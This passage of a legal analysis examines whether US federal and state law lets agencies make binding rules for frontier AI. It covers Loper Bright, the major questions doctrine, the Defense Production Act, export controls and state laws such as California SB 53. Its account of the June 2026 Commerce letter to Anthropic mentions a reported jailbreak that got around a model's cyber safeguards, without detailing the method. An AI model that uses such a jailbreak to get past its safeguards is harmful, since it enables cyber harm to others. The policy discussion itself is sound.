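Merrill thinks Loper Bright did not eliminate implied delegation, and Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, argues that implied delegations still have the same status as express ones. They can point to the Court's own formula, which applies whenever the "best reading" of a statute is that it delegates discretion, whether or not the statute says so expressly. Hickman and Wildermuth (2025), in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, conclude that the decision "functionally eliminates" implied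 delegation as a separate category, at least for rulemaking. They argue that judges can hardly fix the boundaries of a delegation the statute never states, and that all the Court's examples came from statutes with express delegations.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. When Congress tells the EPA to regulate power plants if it finds regulation "appropriate and necessary", the instruction to regulate is express, but the EPA's latitude in deciding what is appropriate comes from the word itself. One could call that latitude implied or part of the express grant. Either way, the dispute is about how much freedom an agency has when it carries out a statute, and an agency with no rulemaking clause cannot gain the power to make rules by finding an ambiguity.

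### Specific, general and hybrid grants

*Loper Bright* requires courts to respect delegated discretion but gives little guidance on how to recognize it. Hickman and Wildermuth propose sorting grants by their wording and location in the statute.

A specific grant names the topic of the rules. For example, the Affordable Care Act lets the health secretary set criteria by regulation for certifying health plans, and the Act's next sentence lists eight that the secretary must include. The wording can be loose as long as Congress has picked the topic. Such grants are very common. A committee of New York tax lawyers counted 550 in the federal tax code.

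A general grant names no topic and usually sits among a statute's administrative provisions. The tax code has one, which allows "all needful rules and regulations" for enforcing the code. Hickman and Wildermuth also call general grants "housekeeping" grants, whether or not rules made under them bind people outside the agency. Merrill and Watts use that term only for grants with no penalty for breaking the rules.

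A hybrid grant puts general wording inside a section about a particular subject. For example, the Clean Air Act's section on nonroad engines, such as those in boats and heavy equipment, lists three pollutants and requires the EPA to consider cost, safety, noise and energy. It ends by allowing the EPA to issue whatever regulations "may be necessary" to enforce the standards. The rest of the section shows what those regulations are for, context that a free-standing general grant lacks.

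Under the proposal, once courts had fixed the boundaries of a specific or hybrid grant, they would review rules made under it only for reasoned decisionmaking. They would use their independent judgment to review rules made under a general grant, giving the agency's view some weight under *Skidmore*. Rules under a general grant could still bind people, but they could only work out what the rest of the statute already requires. A wholly new requirement would be ultra vires. This is much stricter than the "reasonably related" test in *Mourning*.

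The July text of the FRONTIER Act would do well under this scheme. Its instruction to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks is a specific grant. Its catch-all for rules "reasonably necessary" to administer verifier licensing is a hybrid, because it appears in the licensing provisions.

No court has to follow the proposal. Hickman and Wildermuth acknowledge that the Court never mentioned general grants as a category in *Loper Bright*, and they infer its view partly from the absence of any general grant among its examples. Another objection is that Congress wrote forty years of statutes expecting agencies to resolve ambiguities, and may have used general grants for that reason. They answer that an old distinction is more predictable than the case-by-case approach lower courts are now attempting, though they allow that rules under general grants may turn out to survive just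 as often. The objection about older statutes hardly applies to an AI act, since its drafters know about *Loper Bright* and can choose the safer form.

### When the stakes are very high

The major questions doctrine applies to a small group of cases that the Supreme Court calls "extraordinary". In 2000 the Court refused to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, reasoning that Congress would not have delegated a decision of such economic and political significance "in so cryptic a fashion". For some years the Court treated this idea as part of the *Chevron* analysis. Between 2021 and 2023 the Court made it an independent ground for striking down federal action, and the government lost all four cases from that period.

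| Case | Words the government relied on | What it claimed the power to do |
|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) | Regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | Ban evictions across most of the country during the pandemic, with nearly $50 billion at stake |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "safe and healthful working conditions" | Make employers require vaccination or regular testing for 84 million workers |
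| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "best system of emission reduction" | Move electricity generation nationwide away from coal, with billions of dollars in compliance costs |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Power to "waive or modify" student aid provisions | Cancel $430 billion of student debt |

*West Virginia* gives the fullest account of what triggers the major questions doctrine. The Court considered whether the agency had used the power before, how economically and politically significant the action was, and whether the agency relied on explicit language or on "modest words" and "vague terms". The Court has never set a dollar threshold or said how many of these factors must be present.

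In the two pandemic cases, the Court gave heavy weight to how the agencies had used their powers before. No rule under the 1944 disease statute had come close to the size of the eviction ban, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had not made a broad public health rule of this kind in its half century. On the same day it blocked the OSHA rule, the Court upheld the vaccination rule for staff at facilities with Medicare or Medicaid funding. The health department had long set safety conditions for those facilities, so the vaccination rule looked like a larger version of what it already did.

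For AI, the doctrine therefore threatens rules based on old statutes more than rules based on new ones. An agency that finds power over frontier models in an act from the 1950s has to explain why nobody noticed that power earlier. A regulator that Congress created last year would not have that problem, but courts would still consider how much power it claimed and how clearly its statute granted it.

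### The tariff case

The latest major ruling concerned President Trump's claim of power under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The act lets the president respond to foreign threats in various ways, one of which is to "regulate" the "importation" of property in which foreigners have an interest. In 2025 Trump became the first president to use it for tariffs, first on most Canadian, Mexican and Chinese goods, and then at a rate of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point.

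In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. All six agreed on the textual reasoning. The act lists nine verbs, including "block" and "prohibit", but does not mention tariffs or duties. Many statutes give officials the power to regulate, but the government could not name one in which that power included taxation. The act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxation would have made part of the act unconstitutional.

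The six divided over the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts, joined only by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, concluded that the president also needed clear authorization and did not have it. They noted the government's claims that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and support international agreements worth $15 trillion. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented, and Kavanaugh, joined by the other two, argued against applying the doctrine to foreign affairs. Roberts refused to make an exception for foreign tariffs or for emergencies.

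Commentators disagree about where this leaves the doctrine. *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, in the online edition of the California Law Review, focuses not on the thirteen pages that a majority joined but on the other 157, in which the conservative justices disagreed with one another. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, considers the doctrine's future far from settled. Crowell & Moring's *Major Questions, Major Drama* (2026) advises companies to keep raising the doctrine, because a majority of the Court is still willing to use it in some cases. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) still described the Court as split into three camps in July.

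The law firm's advice seems sound for an ordinary domestic rule. All six conservative justices joined the majority in *West Virginia*, and the tariff dissenters objected only to using the doctrine in foreign affairs. But if the government could present a frontier-AI rule as a matter of national security, the three dissenters might not apply the doctrine, and Kagan's group might see no need for it. That would leave three votes for using it. The government would still have to win on the text, which it failed to do in the tariff case.

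The part of the opinion that all six justices joined binds lower courts whatever happens to the doctrine. It is a warning against relying on the word "regulate" to grant a different kind of power. If Congress wants an AI agency to collect a tax from developers, the statute should mention the tax.

### The quarrel over the doctrine

Critics of the doctrine say it lets judges refuse to apply words that Congress chose. Roberts accepted that the statutory text in the earlier cases might, as a matter of "definitional possibilities", have covered what the government did. Legislators use broad phrases like "safe and healthful" because they cannot foresee every hazard, and judges applying the doctrine then treat that breadth as a reason for doubt. Mike Rappaport, an originalist law professor, called it "a made up interpretive method" for reaching the results the majority wanted. Others complain that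 nobody can tell in advance when it applies. Mila Sohoni, quoted by Hickman and Wildermuth, writes that the Court has told us only that in some cases, for some reasons, Congress must speak clearly. The doctrine also weakens an agency's claim to regulate a growing technology under the same statutory words as that technology becomes more important.

The justices who defend the doctrine do so in two ways. Gorsuch bases it on the Constitution. In his tariff concurrence, quoted in Carolina Journal's *SCOTUS rules Trump cannot impose tariffs using emergency powers law*, he wrote that the Constitution lodges lawmaking power "in Congress alone" and that the doctrine protects that arrangement from the executive. Barrett calls it common sense about how people delegate. In *Biden v. Nebraska*, she imagined a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. Those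 words could cover an overnight trip to an amusement park, but most people would want some further sign that the parent meant that. Jonathan Adler, a law professor, similarly argues that the more unusual the power an agent claims, the more evidence one would expect that somebody granted it.

Barrett's account of the major questions doctrine is a better answer than Gorsuch's to the charge that the doctrine ignores the text, because it treats the importance of a decision as evidence of what the words mean. Gorsuch's version would let a judge reject the best reading of a statute for not being clear enough, which needs a constitutional justification that current nondelegation law barely supplies. Neither version does much to reduce the uncertainty, since judges will disagree about which claims of power are surprising. The tariff case gives the doctrine's critics some support, because three justices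 reached the same result without it, although they had an unusually strong textual argument.

### How much Congress may give away

The challenger's last legal argument is that Congress could not delegate the power at all. The "intelligible principle" test for such claims dates from a 1928 tariff case. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down two delegations, both in the National Industrial Recovery Act.

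Earlier courts gave more weight to whether a grant was general or specific, a distinction courts later dropped. In *United States v. Eaton* (1892), the Supreme Court refused to let officials punish someone for breaking a rule made under the general grant in a statute on oleomargarine, a butter substitute. It called the idea "a very dangerous principle". Five years later, in *In re Kollock*, it allowed punishment under a specific grant in the same statute, because Congress had defined the offence and left officials only a matter of detail. According to Hickman and Wildermuth, legal scholars from the 1920s to the 1940s routinely accepted that general grants had no intelligible principle and so could not support binding rules.

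In 2019 the Court seemed ready to tighten the test. *Gundy v. United States* concerned a statute that let the Attorney General "specify the applicability" of sex-offender registration to people convicted before its enactment. Kagan, writing for four justices, read those words with the rest of the statute and concluded that the Attorney General could decide only how to bring such people into the scheme, not whether to, which made the delegation easily valid. Gorsuch, in dissent, read the same words as giving the Attorney General complete discretion. He would have required Congress to make the policy decisions and leave only details to others. Alito was willing to reconsider the test in a later case, and Kavanaugh, who had not taken part, soon expressed interest too.

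The Supreme Court kept the old test in the later case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress requires telephone companies to pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals, but it leaves the FCC to work out how much they must pay. The challengers called this a tax with no ceiling, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. Kagan's majority opinion held that the statute required the FCC to raise what was "sufficient" for the fund's purposes, neither more nor less, and that it described whom the fund should help and what kinds of service it should support. The Court declined to require a numerical cap.

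The majority also repeated that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power. A statute that let an agency control the release of every major AI model would therefore need more guidance than one that let it set the format of safety reports. Even so, a defined type of harm and some criteria for judging it would very probably be enough. Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority and wrote in a concurrence that the major questions doctrine and the end of *Chevron* had already eased many of his concerns about broad delegations. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito would have struck the scheme down.

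### One rule under three statutes

Suppose the imaginary Office of AI Safety issues a rule that nobody may release a frontier model until the Office has approved it, and a developer sues.

In the first version of the statute, Congress tells the Office to study frontier models and advise on their safety but includes no rulemaking clause. The developer wins at the first stage because there is no grant to interpret. Even scholars who believe in implicit delegation would not find rulemaking power in this statute.

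In the second version, the statute makes developers test for dangerous capabilities and report what they find. It sets a fine for breaking the Office's rules, and a general grant allows rules "necessary to carry out this act". Suppose the court accepts, as the D.C. Circuit did in the octane case, that a clause like this can support binding rules. A rule defining "dangerous capability" would have a fair chance, because developers cannot obey the act without knowing what the term means. The approval rule is much harder to defend, because it penalizes the release of a model, whereas Congress penalized the failure to report. The Office would argue under *Mourning* that a report is of little use once the model is public. That is true, but Congress may have chosen reporting because it did not want officials to decide which models reach the market. Under Hickman and Wildermuth's approach, the rule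 fails because it is a new requirement, even without the major questions doctrine. A judge who did use the doctrine would probably rely on the OSHA case, where broad words about safety could not support a new kind of obligation. Reading the clause to allow any rule that makes AI safer would also raise a constitutional doubt, which is another reason for the judge to read it narrowly.

In the third version, the statute itself forbids release without approval. It defines the catastrophic harms the Office should prevent, directs the Office to set tests and criteria by regulation, and requires it to approve a model unless it finds a serious risk of one of those harms. The Office should win on all three legal tests. Congress has explicitly made the major decision, so the developer cannot say that the Office inferred it from vague language. The list of harms supplies an intelligible principle under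 *Consumers' Research*. Gorsuch might still object that "serious risk" leaves too much policy to officials, but Congress could weaken that objection by specifying how likely or how large a harm has to be.

The Office could still lose cases under the third statute. If it refused to approve a model because the model would put accountants out of work, it would exceed the grant. If it set a pass mark for a cyber test but could not explain why that score indicates a serious risk, a court could set the pass mark aside for lack of reasoning.

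## Could existing US statutes support binding rules for frontier AI?

Congress has not passed anything like the third statute, so a federal official who wanted to bind AI developers today would have to rely on laws written for other purposes. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey of such laws by the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that they could not support a full oversight regime, in which the government would track and license advanced chips, the training of frontier models and their release. The survey ranked the statutes that might support part of that regime, with the Defense Production Act and export controls at the top, followed by emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and the FTC's consumer-protection powers. Unlikely candidates ranked much lower, including a 1934 power over radio equipment that, on an adventurous reading,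 might let a president close data centres in an emergency.

The memo estimated how likely the government was to use each power, but not how likely a court was to uphold it. Since then, the government has abandoned its main use of the Defense Production Act for AI and used export controls in a new way.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, to let the president direct industry towards military needs. It has since widened the act's definition of "national defense" several times. Presidents used the act during the COVID-19 pandemic to get ventilators and vaccine supplies made. In October 2026, the administration said it would spend $150 million under the act to boost gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

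The most useful part of the Defense Production Act for AI is section 705, which entitles the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as he finds necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the act. This expressly grants rulemaking power, but only for rules about information. The section also sets a fine or up to a year in prison for wilful refusal, so it would satisfy even the old drafting convention that Merrill and Watts describe. The president has delegated the power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly uses it to survey industries that matter to defence. BIS last surveyed the AI sector in 1994.

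President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the act much more ambitiously. Section 4.2 required Commerce to make developers of the largest models report on their training runs, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The order did not name the provision it relied on, but LawAI concludes that it was mainly section 705, based on the order's wording and Commerce's later statements. By late January 2024, Commerce said it had begun requiring reports, but it did not publish the details.

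In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule to make this a regular duty. A company would have had to report every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, planned to do so within six months, or had a computing cluster above a set size. BIS would then have sent it questions about security and testing. The proposal did not require any particular test or set a pass mark. A company whose model did badly in red-teaming would have had to tell the government but could still have released the model.

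The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and it went no further. Revoking the order removed the instruction to collect the reports but did not change section 705, so a later president could issue a new order and Commerce could propose the rule again.

It is less clear whether the rule would have survived a lawsuit. Critics of the order argued that the act is about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI found both arguments legally dubious, and it seems right, since a duty to report restricts very little and section 705 does not require an emergency. A better objection is that the information has to help the president administer the act. A one-off survey on whether the armed forces can rely on commercial AI models easily serves that purpose. A permanent system for warning officials about dangerous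 models fits it less well, and LawAI acknowledged that past surveys had each covered an industry at one point in time and had not imposed a continuing duty. It also noted President George H. W. Bush's 1992 complaint that using section 705 to survey companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into business owners' lives. But "necessary or appropriate" is the kind of flexible wording that judges should respect under *Loper Bright*. A reporting rule tied closely to defence needs would probably have a reasonable chance.

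### Could the act do more than collect information?

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put government contracts ahead of other work and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense. LawAI describes how a bold administration might use these powers to create a partial licensing scheme. It could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its safety conditions, or order a company that didn't meet them to do other work before developing its next frontier model.

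No president has used the Defense Production Act's allocation power since the Cold War. During the pandemic, officials used priority orders to speed up production, never to stop a company from making something. The president must also find that a material is scarce and critical before using Title I to control its distribution in the civilian market. Chips might meet that test, but a finished AI model is hard to describe as scarce because a company can copy it at almost no cost.

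Congress may narrow Title I further. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would limit the priorities power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026.

Section 704 of the Defense Production Act authorizes the president to issue regulations the president considers appropriate to carry out the act. But the act does not prohibit the sale of dangerous products, so section 704 would probably not support a rule against releasing untested models.

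The act is also close to expiring. Congress has to renew it periodically, and it lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress then renewed it for short periods. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports an extension to 30 September 2026. The president signed a stopgap law at the start of September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and that law also covers the act. A draft of it, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), would move the expiry date to 11 December 2026.

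A few sections of the act never expire, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list section 705 among them. By its own terms, however, section 705 lasts for two years after the act ceases to be in effect. If the act lapsed and a developer then refused to report, a court would have to decide which provision controls.

### Export controls

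The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control the "export, reexport, and in-country transfer" of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies need a licence to send to some or all foreign countries. The bureau can also require a licence because of who will use an item or what they will use it for. The act also counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export.

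Commerce can make binding rules on exports quickly, because the act exempts its export functions from the notice-and-comment procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act. In October 2022, BIS restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, modified two of its chips to fall just outside the limits. In October 2023, BIS extended the rule to the modified chips, and the extension took effect within days of being announced. LawAI quotes Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, promising that if companies redesigned a chip to get around the limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

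BIS can act even faster with an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires one company to get a licence for a certain transaction. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about sales to China and Russia. Such a letter is an order rather than a rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment, often before a broader public restriction.

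The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule briefly put the weights of some advanced AI models on the export control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A year later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models by letter.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the AI developer Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two newest models. Mythos 5 was the more capable in cyber work, and Fable 5 was a version with safeguards meant to block such work. Anthropic confirmed the letter the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg later obtained a copy, and The Straits Times carried its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to apply for a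 licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever located, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so within hours it shut both models off for everyone.

The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the jailbreak. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which officials already knew about and other companies' models could also find.

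The export restrictions lasted eighteen days. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 without a licence and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported on 30 June that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying publicly that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No federal statute required that approval. While it was in force, the export letter worked much like a licensing regime, but it applied to only one developer and had no published criteria.

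### Is using a model an export?

The letter's legal basis was weak in several places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners of every nationality and named no such use. He also cited a section of the 2018 act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies. Officials are supposed to identify the technology first, through a process that includes public comment, so a challenger could question whether they had done this for Mythos or Fable.

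An even harder problem for Commerce is that customers use a model without ever receiving it. The customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In 2016 BIS said that potential access to technology is not a "release" of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. A counterargument in the Harvard Law Review relies on an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not the machine-readable version, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from that version to the source code.

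Rozenshtein offers a better argument for Commerce. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled cyber weapon might itself be technology. That would justify controlling dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were shown to be unable to stop those answers. Rozenshtein also points out that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law went that far. The vote is only modest evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law to avoid an argument in court.

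Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on 23 June, arguing among other things that access is not a release. Now that the controls have ended, a court is less likely to decide the question. Any challenge would also be harder because the 2018 act exempts export decisions from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute on which *Loper Bright* rests. A developer could still raise constitutional claims or argue that Commerce had acted entirely outside its powers. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared the latter kind of claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate attempt that is unlikely to succeed. Commerce may therefore be able to apply this statute more broadly in practice than its wording supports.

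Commerce's export regulations generally exclude software that its maker has released freely to the public, so they apply poorly to developers who post their model weights online. Commerce could try to stop developers from publishing weights, but courts in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption software for violating free speech. LawAI thinks the government would have a somewhat stronger case with model weights, because they instruct a computer but communicate nothing to a human reader.

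### Emergency powers, consumer protection and contracts

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute in the tariff case, lets the president "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions involving a foreign country or national once he declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Executive Order 14110 also used the act. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a model capable of malicious cyber activity.

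LawAI suggested that a president could go further and require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. But the act exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether that covers a model's weights or its answers. *Learning Resources* has since made broad readings of "regulate" in the act riskier. The act also does not cover sales to American customers that involve no foreign interest.

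The FTC Act is the only candidate that plainly covers business between Americans. Courts disagree about whether the FTC can make competition rules, but since 1975 it has had express power to make rules against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC could argue that releasing a frontier model without cyber tests meets this definition.

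The FTC would have a hard time issuing a rule on catastrophic AI risks. The 1975 Magnuson-Moss Act requires it to have reason to believe that a practice is prevalent before it proposes a rule, which would be difficult to show for a catastrophe that has not happened. The FTC has also never regulated weapons risks, which would count against it under the major questions doctrine. LawAI was more hopeful about individual enforcement cases. The FTC has sued companies for careless data security, and most of those cases ended in settlements that required better practices and outside audits. Some settlements required companies to delete models they had built with illegally collected data. LawAI regarded a similar campaign against careless AI developers as a stopgap. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the agency can also demand confidential information for an industry study without accusing anyone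 of wrongdoing, which would give the government another way to get reports if section 705 of the Defense Production Act lapsed.

A president can also tell agencies to put safety conditions in federal contracts, as long as the conditions are closely enough connected to economical and efficient purchasing. LawAI called this test lenient and thought AI safety clauses would probably pass it. That may be too optimistic, since three federal appeals courts refused to let President Biden use the same power to require contractors' staff to be vaccinated. A developer can also avoid the conditions by turning down the contract.

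### Why these powers do not add up to a safety standard

Applying each statute to the cyber-testing duty shows where its power runs out.

| Statute | What the government could probably require | What it could not require |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | A report of any cyber tests the developer has run | That the developer run a test, or pass one before release |
| Export Control Reform Act | A licence to send model weights abroad, with testing as a condition; a licence for foreign customers to use the model is doubtful | Testing of a model that only Americans use |
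| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | During an emergency, limits on some deals with foreigners | Testing before a sale to an American |
| FTC Act | Honest claims about testing, and perhaps better practices from a developer it sues | A testing rule for the whole industry, except after a difficult rulemaking and lawsuit |
| Federal purchasing law | Testing by companies that want government contracts | Testing by anyone else |

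Congress wrote these laws to address military supply, foreign adversaries, consumer fraud and government purchasing. An official who wants a general safety standard has to base it on one of those purposes, and the standard cannot extend beyond that purpose. Combining the statutes helps a little, because the government could learn about a dangerous model from a report and then restrict its export, but it still could not forbid the developer from selling the model in the United States.

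The Anthropic letter is not an exception, even though Americans lost access too, because it did not forbid Anthropic to serve them. A developer able to check its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, and would have had to address Lutnick's safety concerns only when it wanted foreign customers back. The letter also did not bind Anthropic's competitors, including those whose models, according to Anthropic, could find the same flaws.

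LawAI's conclusion that oversight on this scale needs new legislation has therefore held up, even though the government was more willing to improvise than LawAI expected recent administrations to be. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute. Just Security warns that unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules, Commerce may have only private letters to one company at a time. A developer with no foreign customers or staff and no federal contracts could probably release an untested frontier model in the United States without breaking any of these five laws.

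## Have US states given anyone power to make frontier-AI rules?

A developer that none of those five federal laws covers still has to comply with state law. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a statute on frontier models and put state officials in charge of parts of it. State law determines whether those officials can also write binding rules, and each state has its own constitution, courts and statute on administrative procedure. *Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute, and the federal nondelegation doctrine limits only Congress, so neither controls what a state agency may do. State laws can differ widely, as they do in Florida and New York.

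### Florida rejects the "reasonably related" test

Florida's administrative procedure act sets one of the strictest limits in the country on an agency's power to make rules. Under section 120.52(8), a grant of rulemaking authority is "necessary but not sufficient" for a rule. The agency must also point to a specific power or duty in its enabling statute that the rule implements or interprets. Section 120.536 repeats this requirement, and both sections say that an agency may not adopt a rule only because it is "reasonably related to the purpose of the enabling legislation". The rejected test is almost word for word the one the US Supreme Court adopted in *Mourning*, and Florida's courts had used a version of it for years.

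The legislature tried to get rid of it in 1996 by tightening the act's wording, but in 1998 an appeals court read the new text as allowing any rule within the general class of powers that a statute gave the agency. In 1999 legislators amended the act again to exclude that reading too.

In *Southwest Florida Water Management District v. Save the Manatee Club* (2000), a Florida court applied the test to a water district's rule that exempted some developments from environmental permit requirements because officials had approved them years earlier. The court struck down the exemption because no statute provided for it. It said that a statute must contain a specific grant of power for the rule, but that courts should not ask whether the grant is specific enough. Florida legislators can therefore still delegate in broad terms, provided the terms cover the subject of the rule.

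Florida also makes rules easy to challenge. An affected company can contest a proposed rule before an administrative law judge, and the agency must prove that it has the power to make the rule. A rule likely to add more than $1 million in regulatory costs over five years cannot take effect until the legislature ratifies it, and almost any testing rule for frontier models would cost more than that.

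Suppose Florida required developers to report dangerous capabilities and let an agency make the rules "necessary to carry out this act". The agency could probably define "dangerous capability" and specify what the reports must contain. It could not require cyber tests merely on the ground that testing makes reports more useful, although under *Mourning* a federal agency would have had a good argument for requiring them on that ground.

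### New York asks who made the policy

New York courts hold agencies less strictly to the wording of their statutes. An agency may use powers that its statute necessarily implies, and its rules may go beyond the text if they fit the statute's purpose. The courts are more concerned that an agency will stop carrying out the legislature's policy and start making its own.

The leading case is *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). New York's Public Health Council had statutory power to deal with any matter affecting public health, and it used that power to restrict smoking in a wide range of indoor public places. The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, accepted that the statute was constitutional but held that the Council had gone too far. Four circumstances persuaded it:

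- The Council had exempted bars, convention centres and small restaurants and offered waivers for financial hardship, none of which had anything to do with health.
- It had written a full set of rules on a clean slate and was not filling in the details of a legislative policy.
- Legislators had tried for years to agree on broader smoking limits, and about forty bills had failed.
- Drafting the rules had needed no special expertise in health.

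In 2014 the same court used *Boreali* to strike down New York City's ban on selling sugary drinks in containers larger than 16 ounces at restaurants and similar places. The city's Board of Health had weighed public health against business interests and people's freedom to buy what they like, and the majority thought elected legislators should make that choice. Two of the six judges dissented, arguing that the Board had long held wide powers over health.

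One objection to *Boreali* is that its first circumstance could condemn almost every rule, since any sensible regulator weighs costs. The majority in the drinks case tried to answer this by accepting that weighing costs and benefits is part of reasonable regulation, and by treating the four circumstances as overlapping signs rather than a checklist. That makes the test fairer but harder to predict. Agencies do win under it. In 2018 the court upheld a city rule requiring flu vaccination for young children in day care, because legislators had already given the Board of Health a role in immunization. Under both *Boreali* and the major questions doctrine, courts are suspicious when agencies put old, broad powers to new uses. But *Boreali* has no threshold of economic importance, so even a small rule can fail it.

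### What the frontier-AI statutes allow

The statutes in California, New York and Illinois share many definitions but divide up rulemaking power very differently.

| Law | Who has the power | What it covers | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | Office of Emergency Services | Regulations accepting a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's | No deadline |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Department of Technology | No rules, only advice to the legislature on updating definitions | 1 January 2027, then yearly |
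| California SB 813 (2026) | Government Operations Agency | Criteria and procedures for designating independent verification organizations, with no clause on regulations | 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 (2026) | Government Operations Agency | Regulations for AI auditors | No deadline for rules; registry due by 1 January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Rules to implement the act | Act takes effect 1 January 2027 |
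| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Fees on large developers, and consent to a different schedule for risk summaries | Act takes effect 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

No agency appears to have proposed or adopted a rule under any of these laws by December 2026. This is mostly because New York's and Illinois's acts are not yet in force and California's two 2026 laws allow years of preparation.

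### California keeps the definitions for itself

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and requires frontier developers of any size to report critical safety incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These numbers will become outdated, as other fixed thresholds have. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of "foundation model", but legislators removed that power.

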